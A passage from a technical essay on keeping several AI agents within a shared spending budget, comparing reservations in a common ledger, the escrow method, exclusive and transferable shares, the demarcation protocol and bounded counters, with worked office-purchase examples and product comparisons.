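This case involved a single agent in a loop, so it is not evidence of a race between agents, but it shows how large r can become. The agent spent $50,000 in less than an hour, an average of more than $833 a minute. At that rate, a cap that acted 10 minutes late would allow more than $8,000 of spending above its limit, and one that waited a day for billing data would have acted long after the agent had spent all $50,000.

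Each call cost about $3.30 on average. A gateway that checked an up-to-date total before every call could have limited the overshoot to about that much, if the calls were of similar size and ran one at a time. Churchill recommends this kind of check, together with a limit on the number of calls and a rule that the agent must stop when it meets an error it can't resolve. A spending limit alone would not have protected the company's transactions, because the agent also had permission to write directly to the billing databases.

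### When a small overshoot is acceptable

Preventing every overshoot slows agents down, because each action must wait for an up-to-date record. In *Building on Quicksand*, Helland and Campbell (2009) argue that businesses often do better to act on incomplete records and apologise for the occasional mistake.

One example is a database that keeps a backup in another data centre. The main system confirms a transaction to the customer and sends its record to the backup shortly afterwards. If the main system fails in between, the backup carries on without the latest transactions. Waiting for the backup before each confirmation would prevent this, but most organisations find the delay unacceptable and accept a small risk that any given confirmed transaction will be lost.

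The same reasoning can apply to the office budget. Suppose races affect 1% of purchases, and the agents correct each mistake by returning an item for a $15 fee. The average cost is 15 cents per purchase, which may be preferable to making every agent wait. But waiting would barely affect three agents that buy only occasionally, so tolerating races makes more sense when requests are very frequent or when an agent can't reach the ledger.

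The argument also depends on mistakes being rare and small. Helland and Campbell assume that a component either works correctly or stops. An agent in a retry loop does neither, and it may keep spending throughout a billing delay. Agents that start together can race repeatedly, so a gap that would seldom matter between two human shoppers may cause an overshoot in every run, as it did in Khan's test.

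Businesses also have to weigh the harm of exceeding a budget against the harm of stopping. Willison acknowledges the objection that companies don't want their applications to fail because of a budget, but expects most to prefer errors to an unexpected bill of $10,000 or more. That preference can differ for a hospital's booking system or a shop on its busiest day. Stopping can also destroy data. AWS permanently deletes a paused project's data if the customer takes no action for 90 days, and one of its optional early controls can delete the weights of a customised model.

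An apology is useful only if someone can correct the mistake without unacceptable loss. It fails for irreversible actions, such as disclosing a secret, and is inadequate when the limit protects someone other than the user, such as a patient whose total dose from several pumps must stay within a limit. Even one overshoot may be too many in these cases, so the agent has to wait for the shared check before acting.

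A user can set different rules for small purchases and for expensive or irreversible actions. Suppose A, B and C may each have one unrecorded purchase of up to $10 at a time, while anything irreversible or over $10 must go through a ledger that checks and records it in one step. When the ledger approves a larger purchase, each agent may have one small purchase still unrecorded, so actual spending can exceed the recorded total by up to 3 × $10 = $30. If the gateway uses the careful check with a working limit of $470, the agents can make small purchases without waiting for each other's charges to appear and still never spend more than $500.

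## Reserving money in a common ledger before each action

If the gateway reserves money before an agent pays, no other agent can spend that money in the meantime. Reservations prevent both races and stale balances, but the maximum charge for each action must be known in advance.

### The admission rule

Let S be the total of settled charges, R the total of current reservations and B the budget. When an agent requests an action with maximum charge m, the gateway accepts only if:

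S + R + m ≤ B.

If the gateway accepts, it adds m to R. The check and the addition must form one indivisible step. When the gateway learns the actual charge c, it settles the reservation by subtracting m from R and adding c to S. If the action doesn't take place, the gateway releases the reservation by subtracting m from R.

Under this rule, S + R can never exceed B. Accepting a request keeps the sum within B, and releasing it lowers the sum. Settling it changes the sum by c − m, which is never positive if m was the maximum. The true total never exceeds S + R, because each pending action costs at most its reservation, so the limit holds after every action, as the definition requires. This assumes that agents can't bypass the gateway, that no charge exceeds its reservation, and that the gateway never releases money for an action that may still go through.

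Suppose A wants chairs for $200 with up to $20 for delivery, B wants a monitor for at most $200, and C has found a cheaper printer for at most $120:

| Step | Settled | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| A reserves $220 | $0 | $220 | $280 |
| B reserves $200 | $0 | $420 | $80 |
| C requests $120 and the gateway refuses | $0 | $420 | $80 |
| A pays $200 and the gateway releases $20 | $200 | $200 | $100 |
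| B's shop cancels and the gateway releases $200 | $200 | $0 | $300 |
| C reserves $120 | $200 | $120 | $180 |
| B reserves $180 for another monitor | $200 | $300 | $0 |
| C pays $110 and the gateway releases $10 | $310 | $180 | $10 |
| B pays $180 | $490 | $0 | $10 |

The agents get all three items for $490. No agent holds a lock on the ledger while it shops, so A could take an hour over its order without delaying B or C. The same rule prevents the earlier overshoot, in which A and B each spent $80 when only $100 was left. Whichever agent reserves first leaves only $20 free, so the gateway refuses the other agent's request.

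*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a reservation from a "preflight" check, which rejects a request that can't fit but holds no money for one that can. The check prevents pointless attempts, but two agents can pass it at the same time. The ledger database TigerBeetle has reservation built in. According to its *Two-Phase Transfers*, a program first creates a pending transfer and later either posts it, which completes the payment, or voids it. The program can take only one of these steps, once, and neither can break the account's limit.

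### The escrow method

The idea comes from databases. A database commonly prevents lost updates by locking a record until a transaction either commits, which makes its changes permanent, or aborts, which undoes them. O'Neil (1986), in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, explained why this works poorly when transactions are long. In one example, a customer asks what ten gross of widgets would cost and whether they are in stock. The clerk has to run most of the order to work out discounts, delivery and tax, and then the customer needs time to decide. Nobody else can sell widgets while the stock record is locked, but if the database unlocks it, the widgets may be gone when the customer agrees. Similarly, if A locked the office ledger while it compared chairs for ten minutes, B couldn't buy even a $5 cable.

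IBM's Fast Path system already avoided long locks by checking the stock twice, once at the request and again at commit. An order that passed the first check could still fail the second. An agent that has already paid a shop can't simply discard the payment the way a database discards a failed order.

O'Neil's method locks only the amount that a transaction needs, as an escrow officer sets aside the funds for one deal and leaves the rest of a company's account open. The exact amount that will remain is then uncertain, so the database tracks the lowest and highest amounts possible. When a transaction sets aside an amount, the lowest value falls by that amount and the highest stays the same. If the transaction commits, the highest value falls by the amount used and the lowest rises by the amount left unused. If it aborts, the lowest value rises by the full amount set aside.

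In the table above, once A has reserved $220 and B $200, either purchase may still succeed or fail, so the money left could end up as $500, $280, $300 or $80. C's request for $120 would fit in the first three cases, but in the fourth it would bring the total to $540, so the gateway refuses it. A request that the system has granted must remain valid whichever of the other transactions commit or abort, and in whatever order. Twenty pending requests have more than a million combinations of outcomes, but the system only has to check the request against the lowest possible balance. That balance is B − S − R in the terms used above, so the admission rule already makes this check.

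The method can also protect conditions other than the overall limit. In O'Neil's example, a warehouse has 100 units. Transaction 1 sets aside 50, so the final stock could be anywhere from 50 to 100. Transaction 2 then sets aside 20 on condition that at least 30 remain, which widens the range to 30 to 100. Transaction 1 then asks for 20 more, on condition that the stock doesn't fall below zero. The request could leave as few as 10 units, which meets that condition, but the system refuses it because it has already guaranteed transaction 2 a minimum of 30. O'Neil doubts that such individual conditions are worth the added complexity and prefers fixed limits set by an administrator.

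The ledger approves or refuses each escrow request immediately instead of holding it until money becomes free, which avoids deadlock. Suppose agents A and B have each reserved $230 and each needs another $60 to finish. Only $40 is free, so if both agents waited for the money, they would wait forever. After an immediate refusal, either agent can cancel its purchase or choose something cheaper.

The highest possible value of the remaining budget also shows whether a refused request might succeed later. When the gateway first refused C's $120, nothing had been settled and up to $500 could still become free, so C had reason to try again. If the agents had already spent $400, at most $100 could remain and C should give up. If the gateway returns the same error in both cases, the agent may keep retrying, and each attempt costs money in model usage.

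O'Neil expected such borderline refusals to be rare, because a business usually has plenty of stock for a long time and then runs out quickly. That reasoning applies to a budget that pays for thousands of small model calls, but not to three agents sharing $500, because each purchase takes a large part of the budget.

Databases still use this approach. Oracle offers "lock-free reservations", in which a transaction reserves the amount it needs while others continue to update the same row. Oracle records each reservation in a separate journal table and locks the row only briefly, at commit.

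### Finding the maximum charge

For a purchase, the agent can send the shop an order with a maximum price, as described earlier, and reserve that price plus any tax and delivery. For a call to a language model, the gateway can calculate the maximum charge by counting or estimating the tokens in the request and limiting the tokens in the answer. Suppose a request has 10,000 tokens at $3 per million and the answer may have at most 4,000 tokens at $15 per million. The maximum charge is 3 cents for the input plus 6 cents for the output, or 9 cents. If the model answers in 500 tokens, the call costs 3.75 cents and the gateway releases the remaining 5.25 cents.

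A whole task has no such natural maximum. *TokenCast* (2026) notes that any step can trigger further model calls, and that text left over from earlier steps makes every later call larger. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) ran eight models on the same coding problems, four times each. The most expensive runs generally cost twice as much as the cheapest runs of the same problem, and costs varied most on the most expensive problems. Twice the cost of one past run is therefore not a safe maximum for the next. *TokenCast* updates its forecast of the remaining cost as the agent works, which can help a user decide whether to continue, but the forecast can be too low.

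The gateway can instead reserve money for each call separately. This keeps total spending within the limit, but the budget may run out when the task is half finished. Reserving an enforced maximum for the whole task would avoid that, but other agents could not use the reserved money until the task ends.

### The cost of caution

Khan measured how far reservations exceeded actual costs for model calls. The simplest method estimates a request's tokens from its length in bytes and applies a safety margin, which for Anthropic's models doubles the estimate. The worst undercount Khan observed was by a factor of 1.88, on requests with nested tool descriptions, so the doubling was only slightly more than enough.

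This static method reserved four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, because a minority of calls with very large reservations raised the average. An adaptive method reduced the median to 2.1 times without slowing the calls. Requesting an exact token count reduced it to about 1.0 to 1.1 times but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call on average. The exact count covers only the input, so the ratio is this low only when answers also come close to their maximum length or cost little compared with the input.

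Comparing four to six times with 2.1 times overstates the benefit of the adaptive method, because the first range reflects averages and the second figure is a median. Khan also reports that calls used 25.5% of the reserved money with the static method and 47.5% with the adaptive one. On that measure, the adaptive method needs a little over half as much money in reserve as the static method.

Reserving more than a call costs limits how many calls can run at once, though it doesn't raise the bill, because the gateway releases what the call doesn't use. If a budget is $10 and each call costs 10 cents but reserves 50, only 20 calls can start together, although the budget could pay for 100. Once less than 50 cents remains, the gateway refuses every call, even if the remaining money could pay for as many as four. The unused money is a small part of a $10 budget but could be almost half of a $1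 budget.

Khan's test of the race condition shows the same effect. The cap was 0.06 cents, and each of three agents tried to make a call that cost 0.023 cents but reserved 0.031. The version with a lock never overspent, but it admitted only one call in each trial because two reservations came to 0.062 cents, even though two calls would have cost only 0.046. Large reservations can also be expensive for a business that pays in advance. Khan estimates that a service running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would have to commit $3,000 a day to cover $500 of actual use.

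### Charges that exceed the reservation

The guarantee fails if a call can cost more than the maximum charge reserved for it. Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and providers bill for it even when they don't show it. Khan puts this hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer and warns that the usual limit on output tokens doesn't cover it. In the earlier example, the gateway reserved 9 cents, but the call would cost about 34 cents if the 500-token answer came with 20,000 hidden tokens at the same price.

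Whether this can happen depends on what the provider's limit counts. If the limit covers hidden and visible tokens together, the original calculation still holds. If it covers only the visible answer, the operator has to set a separate limit on reasoning and add its cost to the reservation, about 1.5 cents for 1,024 tokens at $15 per million. Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own reasoning controls, because a reservation can't stop a call from using more tokens once it has started.

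The gateway also needs an accurate report of the charge when it settles. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which every call stayed within its reservation but the provider reported only half the true cost. The gateway released too much money, and 666 sessions exceeded the budget, with a mean excess of 13.9%. When the provider reported a fifth of the true cost, every session exceeded the budget, by an average of 138%. Comparing the ledger with the true bill after every three calls reduced the number of sessions over budget to 593 and the average excess to 23%. False reports would not affect a gateway that never released unused money, but with reservations of four to six times the actual cost, it could use only about a fifth of its budget.

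### Four sub-agents and a five-cent cap

Khan tested a shared pool on live model calls by connecting the budget library to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust. Before each call, the software reserved the worst-case cost from the pool, and afterwards it returned the unused amount. Four sub-agents running at the same time under a joint cap of $0.05 spent $0.0400 in total.

A companion test with a single agent helps explain why a fifth of the money remained. That agent completed 22 of its 40 tasks for $0.0404 before the software refused the other 18, and reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost. Each call cost about $0.0018, so a typical reservation was about $0.0104. The remaining $0.0096 would have covered about five more calls at that average cost, but it was slightly less than a typical reservation, so the software could not guarantee that another call would stay within the cap.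 Khan estimates that the 40 tasks would have cost $0.073 without a cap.

The sub-agents made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls because the pool was first come, first served. The admission rule enforces the total limit but doesn't divide the total fairly or give priority to the most important work. In the office example, a fast agent could reserve money for desk lamps before a slower one asked for the only printer. The result comes from one framework and one kind of task, so it shows that the method can work in practice but provides little evidence of how often other systems would implement it correctly.

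### What current products do

Many gateways, including the widely used LiteLLM, treat each model call as a separate request and charge it to an access key, a user or a team. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes reserving money before each call as the default. The gateway estimates the call's maximum cost from the request and the model's price, rejects the call if that amount exceeds the remaining budget, and later replaces the reservation with the actual cost. Khan's earlier tests found that LiteLLM checked costs only after each call, so the documented control is stronger than the one Khan tested.

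LiteLLM can't reserve money for some requests. Some image and audio services have no token price, so for these it can only compare past spending with the limit. It also can't price a batch job when a user submits it, because the request contains a reference to a file instead of the prompts.

Microsoft argues that a gateway that counts spending by key can miss the total cost of an agent's run, since one run may use several keys, providers and programs. Its TokenOps system attaches the same identifier to every call in a run and charges them all to one budget. During development, a research agent and a summarising agent each kept a separate count of spending against a shared $2 budget, so together they could have spent $4. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count to a shared ledger. TokenOps now also refuses a call, or lowers the maximum length of its answer, if the call's worst-case cost exceeds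 the remaining budget.

That check was enough for the two agents in Microsoft's test because one finished before the other started. For agents that run at the same time, the worst-case amount also has to stay reserved. Microsoft doesn't describe such a reservation, and its sample code reads the spending and registers the new call in separate steps, so two simultaneous calls might both pass the check. In 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. These gains come from several measures combined, including cheaper models and loop detection, so they don't show how much the shared ledger contributed.

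Docker, which makes tools for running software, lets several agents draw on one named budget. Docker's *Budget* explains that if each sub-agent had its own allowance, a run could multiply its limit by starting more sub-agents. The software checks the total only between turns, so a turn already under way can exceed the limit. In Anthropic's *Session budgets*, all the threads of a session also share one budget, and the overshoot can be as large as one model request per thread. In its example, a session with a 50-cent limit stops at 53 cents.

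| Control | What shares one budget | Check before a model call |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | All calls by a key, user or team | Reserves the estimated maximum |
| TokenOps, by Microsoft | All calls in one run | Tests whether the worst case fits |
| Docker | All agents assigned to the same budget | Compares past spending with the limit |
| Anthropic | All threads in one session | Compares past spending with the limit |

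One product can use both methods. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a separate cap on each agent session. LiteLLM adds up the session's costs after each call and checks the total against the cap before the next. The sample error message shows $5.0032 spent against a limit of $5.

Spending can also exceed the limit if a reservation underestimates what an action will cost. Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement*, the documentation of an experimental gateway, describes checking the budget and reserving money in one indivisible step, but the gateway assumes by default that every request will cost 10 cents. With $1 left, it would admit ten simultaneous requests. If each cost $3.30, the average in the case that Mandiant described, the total would be $33.

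A budget for each run doesn't limit the total across runs. Anthropic can apply the same cap to each of a deployment's sessions, but ten sessions capped at $20 may still spend $200 together. An organisation may therefore also need a limit on the whole account. All these products limit the cost of running agents, not what the agents buy. To protect the office's $500, the payment tool has to apply the admission rule itself.

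### A slow or unreachable ledger

Every reservation has to update the same total, so the ledger can become a bottleneck. Jepsen's *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, an independent test of the TigerBeetle database, explains that the database sends all writes through a single processor core on one machine. This avoids delays when many transactions compete for the same record, but it limits the system to what one machine can do.

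Few agent teams would come near that limit. A thousand agents that each make a call every two seconds need 500 reservations and 500 settlements a second. At a tenth of a millisecond per operation, these would occupy the core for a tenth of the time. Network delay is likely to matter more. A strict check in TokenOps requires a trip across the network before every call, so by default the software reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared ledger afterwards. This is faster, but it again lets agents act on a stale balance.

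Reservations also have to survive a restart. Suppose A has reserved $220 and B $200, and the ledger loses both reservations when it restarts. It would show $500 free, and C could reserve all of it, so the agents could spend $920 in total. O'Neil's method can prevent this by writing each reservation to disk before confirming it. Docker keeps its counters only in memory, so a restart resets the agents' budget.

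If the gateway can't reach the ledger, it can't check how much money is left. It can either fail open, allowing requests anyway, or fail closed, refusing them. Lens, a platform for running agents, fails open so that agents can keep working, according to its *Spending Controls* documentation. LiteLLM's limit on total spending also fails open if the operator hasn't connected a database. The software logs a warning when it starts but doesn't block any requests.

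LiteLLM normally relies on a fast counter to track spending, but after a restart the counter may show an old, lower total. Operators can choose a stricter setting that also checks the main database and fails closed, rejecting a request if neither source can confirm the spending. To limit the extra load, each server may reuse a database reading for a few seconds.

Failing open exposes the user to extra spending equal to the agents' spending rate multiplied by the length of the outage. A 30-minute outage could add $60 at $2 a minute, or about $25,000 at the $833 a minute in Mandiant's case. An outage and runaway spending may also occur together, because an agent stuck in a loop can overload the ledger with requests and so remove its own limit. Failing closed prevents this, but then a ledger fault stops every agent, and so can an attacker who is able to disable the ledger.

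Whether to fail open or closed depends on whether overspending or stopped work would do more harm. Failing open may suit a customer service system with cheap calls and a second limit at the provider. Large or irreversible purchases should wait. Failing closed need not interrupt work that the ledger has already approved. If A holds a recorded reservation for $220, it can still buy the chairs during an outage, because no other agent can claim that money when the ledger returns. New reservations have to wait, unless the user has given each agent an exclusive share of the budget in advance.

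## Dividing the budget into exclusive shares

An exclusive share is a part of the budget that only one agent or site may spend. If each agent has its own share, a local gateway can approve that agent's purchases from its own records, even when it can't reach a common ledger. But one agent can run out of money while another has plenty left.

### Why local checks are now enough

Let the shares be B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ, none of them negative, with a sum of at most B. Let sᵢ be the amount that agent i has spent or reserved. Each local gateway applies the admission rule with Bᵢ in place of B, so:

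sᵢ ≤ Bᵢ, for every i.

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≤ B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ ≤ B.

The second line holds at every moment, no matter what the agents know about each other. With these shares, spending is what Bailis and colleagues call invariant confluent.

Each gateway must still check and reserve in one indivisible step, because a single agent can place two orders at once. Shares must also never be negative. Suppose one agent holds $500, another holds nothing, and the first transfers −$50 to the second. The shares are now $550 and −$50, which still add up to $500, but the first agent can spend $550. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by handing work to another. The next version fixed this.

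Exclusive shares also limit how much a runaway agent can spend. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with four agents, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. If each agent had held a share of $1,000, the loop would have cost at most $2,000 and the other two agents could have continued. With a common ledger, the looping agents could have used up the whole budget.

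### Stranded budget

Suppose the user gives A $200, B $150 and C $150. A has spent its $200 and needs $50 more for a purchase, while C has spent nothing. A's gateway has to refuse the purchase even though the group can afford it. C's $150 is stranded budget, money that is unspent but unavailable to the agent that needs it.

Small shares can also leave money unusable when every agent wants to buy. If the user divides $500 equally among ten agents and each item costs $30, every agent buys one item and has $20 left. Together they buy ten items for $300, whereas a common ledger would have let them buy sixteen for $480. In general, if no item costs more than m, each agent can be left with almost m that it can't spend, or almost n × m across n agents. With a common ledger, the unusable remainder is less than m.

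The problem gets worse when the orchestrator doesn't know how many sub-agents it will need. Zhu and Wang point out that it must then set aside a share for every agent it might start. If it allows for ten and starts three, $350 of the $500 goes unused.

*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) found a similar effect when a budget for improving the software around an agent was divided. Splitting the budget equally among four components gave the agent a success rate of 65.7% on one benchmark, while spending half the budget on the most promising component alone gave 76.1%. The paper attributes this to each quarter being too small to produce a useful improvement. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because spending the full budget on that component gave only 72.4%, and concentrating the budget did not help on a second benchmark.

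### The demarcation protocol

Agents can avoid some of this waste by transferring money between shares, but a careless transfer can break the limit. In *The Demarcation Protocol*, Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina (1994) worked out a safe order of steps for these transfers. In one of their examples, a project site records its expenses, company headquarters records the project's budget, and expenses must never exceed the budget. The expenses can change, and headquarters may cut the budget.

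Expenses start at 0 and the budget at 20. The project site keeps a ceiling that its expenses may not exceed, and headquarters keeps a floor below which it may not cut the budget. Both start at 10. The rule is:

expenses ≤ ceiling ≤ floor ≤ budget.

The project can therefore spend up to 10, and headquarters can cut the budget to 10, without either asking the other. Lowering the ceiling or raising the floor is always safe because it widens the gap between them. Raising the ceiling or lowering the floor narrows the gap, so it is safe only if the other site has first moved its own line to make room. A site also can't move its line past its current figure, so headquarters can't raise the floor above the current budget of 20.

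Suppose the project needs to spend 15:

1. The project site asks headquarters to raise the floor by 5.
2. Headquarters checks that the budget is at least 15 and records the new floor. It could also refuse.
3. Headquarters sends a message that it has raised the floor by 5.
4. The project site receives the message and raises its ceiling from 10 to 15.

Headquarters has to act first because it is giving up some of its freedom to cut the budget. If the project site raised its ceiling first and spent 15, headquarters might cut the budget to 12 before it heard about the change. Expenses would then exceed the budget by 3.

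If the message in step 3 gets lost, the floor is 15 and the ceiling is still 10. The project can't spend the extra 5 units and headquarters can't cut them, but the limit still holds. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina prove that it holds in general by matching every unsafe change with an equal safe change that came before it. Khan makes the same choice in the Rust library, which stops a program from copying a budget but lets it lose one, because a lost budget can only lead to underspending.

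Each message states the size of the change instead of the new limit, so messages can arrive in any order. But a message that took effect twice would raise the ceiling to 20 while the floor was only 15, so the receiver must be able to recognise duplicates. Zhu and Wang give every transfer an identifier and treat the money as in transit, so neither side can spend it until a permanent record marks the transfer as accepted or cancelled. The sender can't take the money back just because it has waited an hour for a reply, since the receiver may already have accepted it.

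The limits on A, B and C are all ceilings on spending, so lowering a share is safe but raising one is not. To give A $50, C first lowers its own share from $150 to $100 and then sends the message. The shares add up to $450 until A raises its own from $200 to $250. C must also name A as the recipient, because if it only announced that it had released $50, A and B might both claim the money.

The protocol doesn't determine how much to transfer. One policy divides the unspent money equally whenever an agent gets close to its limit. Under another, a site that receives a request gives away half of what it has left. With the second policy, simultaneous requests can produce limits that depend on when the requests occur. In one example, two sites with a joint limit of 100 end up with limits of 43 and 57, which they couldn't have reached by handling the requests one after the other. The limits still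 add up to 100, so a poor policy can't cause overspending, though it can waste money.

Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina also used assumed processing and network times to estimate how their demarcation protocol would perform against two-phase commit, in which the sites lock the relevant records and exchange messages before each transaction becomes final. If no transaction hit a limit, the demarcation protocol would handle 563 short transactions a second, compared with 308 under two-phase commit, or 16.6 long ones, compared with 13.3. Even if every transaction first had to obtain a higher limit, a short one would take 228 milliseconds, compared with 340 under two-phase commit.

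### The bounded counter

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) builds transferable shares into a data type called the bounded counter. The counter is designed for databases that keep copies, or replicas, in several data centres. Its distance from the limit is its stock of rights. A counter that stands at 40 and must not fall below 10 has 30 rights, and each unit subtracted uses one.

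Every replica keeps a table R of where rights were created and transferred, and a list U of the rights each replica has used. In the office example, one right is worth $1. Suppose the user issues all $500 at A's site, which transfers $150 each to B and C. A then spends $200 and B spends $100, and C transfers $50 to A:

| Recorded by | To A | To B | To C | Used (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 150 | 150 | 200 |
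| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 500 in A's own column is the amount created there, and the other entries are transfers. Replica i may spend:

R[i][i] + (sum of R[j][i]) − (sum of R[i][j]) − U[i], where both sums run over every j other than i.

A replica can spend what it created plus what it received, minus what it gave away and what it used. Replica A can spend 500 + 50 − 300 − 200 = $50, B can spend 150 − 100 = $50, and C can spend 150 − 50 = $100. Together they have $200 left, which is the original $500 minus the $300 already spent.

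A replica can use this formula safely even when its copy of the table is out of date. Only A changes A's row, so A's copy always includes everything A has spent or given away. The only change to its share that the copy can lack is a transfer from another replica, which would make A underestimate its share. Until C's $50 transfer appears in A's copy, for example, A calculates that it has nothing left.

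Entries in the table never decrease, so two replicas merge their copies by taking the larger value of each entry. Receiving the same copy twice has no effect, so the counter avoids the demarcation protocol's problem with duplicate messages. A replica's request for more rights includes the number it has already received from the giver. If the giver has transferred more than that, the giver ignores the request because an earlier transfer is still on its way.

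Replicas exchange rights in the background before running out. A replica whose holdings fall below a threshold requests half the difference between its holdings and those of a replica with more. The giver never transfers more than half of what it has. If A has nothing and C has $150, A requests $75, which C can transfer in full because it is half of C's holdings.

Balegas and colleagues tested their bounded counter across three Amazon data centres, on the US east and west coasts and in Europe. Several clients subtracted from a counter that started at 6,000. An ordinary replicated counter went past its limit, and by more as clients were added, while the bounded counter never did. Most operations finished quickly without contacting another data centre. A few were slow because a replica had to fetch more rights, and these became more common as the counter neared its limit. The faster of their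 two versions added about 2 milliseconds to each operation. It handled more operations a second than the ordinary counter, but only because it combined many updates into one write. Without this, it was much slower than the ordinary counter.

If a data centre fails permanently, the others can use the table to work out which rights it held. For payments, reassigning those rights is safe only if the others know everything the failed centre spent. Suppose C buys something for $80 and is destroyed before it can share its record. The others would see $100 unspent and could reassign all of it, so total spending could reach $580.

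*Just-Right Consistency* (2018) applies the bounded counter to a health system's budget, which rises with payments received and falls with purchases. The paper uses the demarcation protocol for transfers between replicas. *Stingray* (2025) uses a version of the bounded counter for cryptocurrency balances.

### Choosing the shares

Equal shares need no forecast, but they work badly when costs differ. Suppose the chairs cost $200, the monitor $180 and a cheaper printer $120, for a total of $500. With equal shares of about $167, only C can buy its item. Shares of $200, $180 and $120 would cover all three, but the user would have to know the prices in advance.

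When the agents' results improve gradually with spending, the user can choose shares by expected benefit. *ZEBRA* (2026) asks a language model to estimate how the quality of each phase of a task depends on the money spent on it. Let qᵢ(bᵢ) be the estimated quality of phase i with a share of bᵢ. If the overall quality is the sum of these and each curve flattens as spending rises, the best split gives every funded phase the same marginal benefit:

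q₁′(b₁) = q₂′(b₂) = … = λ.

If one phase had a higher marginal benefit than another, moving a dollar to it would improve the result. Software tries different values of λ until the shares add up to the budget. On 150 coding tasks, this method did better than letting a language model choose the shares directly, and on a question-answering task it scored 9.5 percentage points higher. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that the advantage grew as budgets became tighter and tasks harder. The method is less suitable for buying office equipment, because $199 towards a $200 set of chairs buys nothing.

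Shares that change on request depend less on a forecast. *EULER* (2026), a system in which agents look for useful links between areas of mathematics, compared four ways of dividing the same total budget. Reallocating money after each round of tests led to two more verified solutions than dividing it once using first-round scores. The proportion of the budget spent on links that the system later rejected was also seven percentage points lower. These are small differences in one system, but they suggest that early results can improve how a budget is divided.

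A lease is a share that expires at a set time, so an idle agent can't hold money forever. If C's lease ends at noon, the user can give its unused $150 to A. But C may have sent an order at 11:59 that the shop hasn't confirmed. Zhu and Wang stress that the end of a lease doesn't prove that an earlier order failed. The gateway must refuse new orders under the expired lease and keep the unconfirmed order's maximum charge reserved.

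### What each side can spend during a partition

A partition is a period in which parts of a system cannot communicate. Suppose each agent holds $150, the remaining $50 is unassigned, and a partition separates A from C. The user wants either agent to be able to spend the $50, but not both. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can guarantee this. As with separate checks, neither gateway can detect whether the other agent is also buying, so if each must approve when only its own agent needs the $50, both will approve when both agents need it.

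Letting each gateway decide at random doesn't help, because both might still approve. The user has to assign the $50 to one gateway in advance or accept that neither can spend it until the connection returns.

Money already in a share remains usable. Zhu and Wang also prove that each side of a partition can spend no more than it held when the partition began, so total spending stays within the budget. Agents on the same side can still transfer money to each other. If C sent A $50 just before the partition and A hasn't accepted it, that money stays in transit.

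### Why a single owner needs no agreement

Research on cryptocurrencies explains more generally why exclusive ownership removes the need for coordination. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) studies how much agreement a payment system needs to prevent people from spending the same money twice. Processes reach consensus when each makes a proposal and they settle on one of those proposals. An object's consensus number is the largest number of processes that can always reach consensus using such objects and ordinary shared memory, even if some processes crash.

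An account with one owner has consensus number 1, so the owner doesn't need to reach agreement with anyone. The owner decides the order of its own withdrawals, and others can only add money, so an old reading of the balance may be too low but never too high. The bounded counter is safe for the same reason.

An account with k owners has consensus number k. The proof shows that the k owners could use the account to reach consensus. The account starts with a balance of 2k, and the owners are numbered from 1 to k. Each owner p writes down its proposal, tries to withdraw 2k − p and then reads the balance. With three owners, the account holds 6, and A, B and C try to withdraw 5, 4 and 3. Any two of these add up to at least 7, so exactly one withdrawal succeeds. The remaining balance is 1 if A succeeded, 2 if B did and 3 if C did. All three can therefore read the winner's number from the balance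 and adopt that owner's proposal.

Software that manages a shared account therefore has to be able to solve consensus among the owners. According to *The Consensus Number of Untraceable Cryptocurrencies* (2026), objects with a lower consensus number cannot be combined to build one with a higher number. But only the owners need to agree, so if A, B and C share an account, the company's other agents don't have to take part.

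The owners also don't need consensus for every payment. *CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh, Ponomarev and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol that uses consensus only when simultaneous payments would together exceed the balance. It can't find such conflicts by comparing payments in pairs. For example, any two of the first office purchases, for $200, $180 and $190, fit within $500, but all three together don't. The protocol's flexibility makes payments slower. A payment with no others competing for the balance takes five network round trips, compared with two in some protocols that allow only one owner.

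### A common ledger and shares on the same workload

Suppose the agents make six purchases with a total price of $490. Between 10:00 and 11:00, none of them can reach the ledger or the other agents. The common ledger fails closed, and the shares start at $200 for A, $150 for B and $150 for C:

| Time | Request | Common ledger | Fixed shares | Transferable shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A, $150 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
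| 9:10 | B, $100 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| 9:20 | A, $90 | Approved | Refused, since A has $50 | Approved after C transfers $40 |
| 10:10 | C, $60 | Waits until 11:00 | Approved | Approved |
| 10:20 | B, $40 | Waits until 11:00 | Approved | Approved |
| 11:10 | A, $50 | Approved | Approved | Approved after C transfers $50 |
| | Total spent | $490 | $400 | $490 |
| | Unused | $10 | $100 | $10 |

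All three methods keep the total within $500. The common ledger uses the money well but delays two purchases, which would be lost if the offers expired before 11:00. Fixed shares keep working through the outage but block an affordable purchase and leave $100 unspent. Transferable shares let the agents make every purchase without waiting for the connection to return, and the agents have to contact each other only twice.

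The result depends on when the requests arrive. If A had asked for its $90 at 10:30, it couldn't have obtained $40 from C and would have had to wait, as it would with a common ledger. The earlier transfer also reduces what C can buy during the outage from $150 to $110. Without an outage, the common ledger would have approved all six purchases immediately and needed no transfers.

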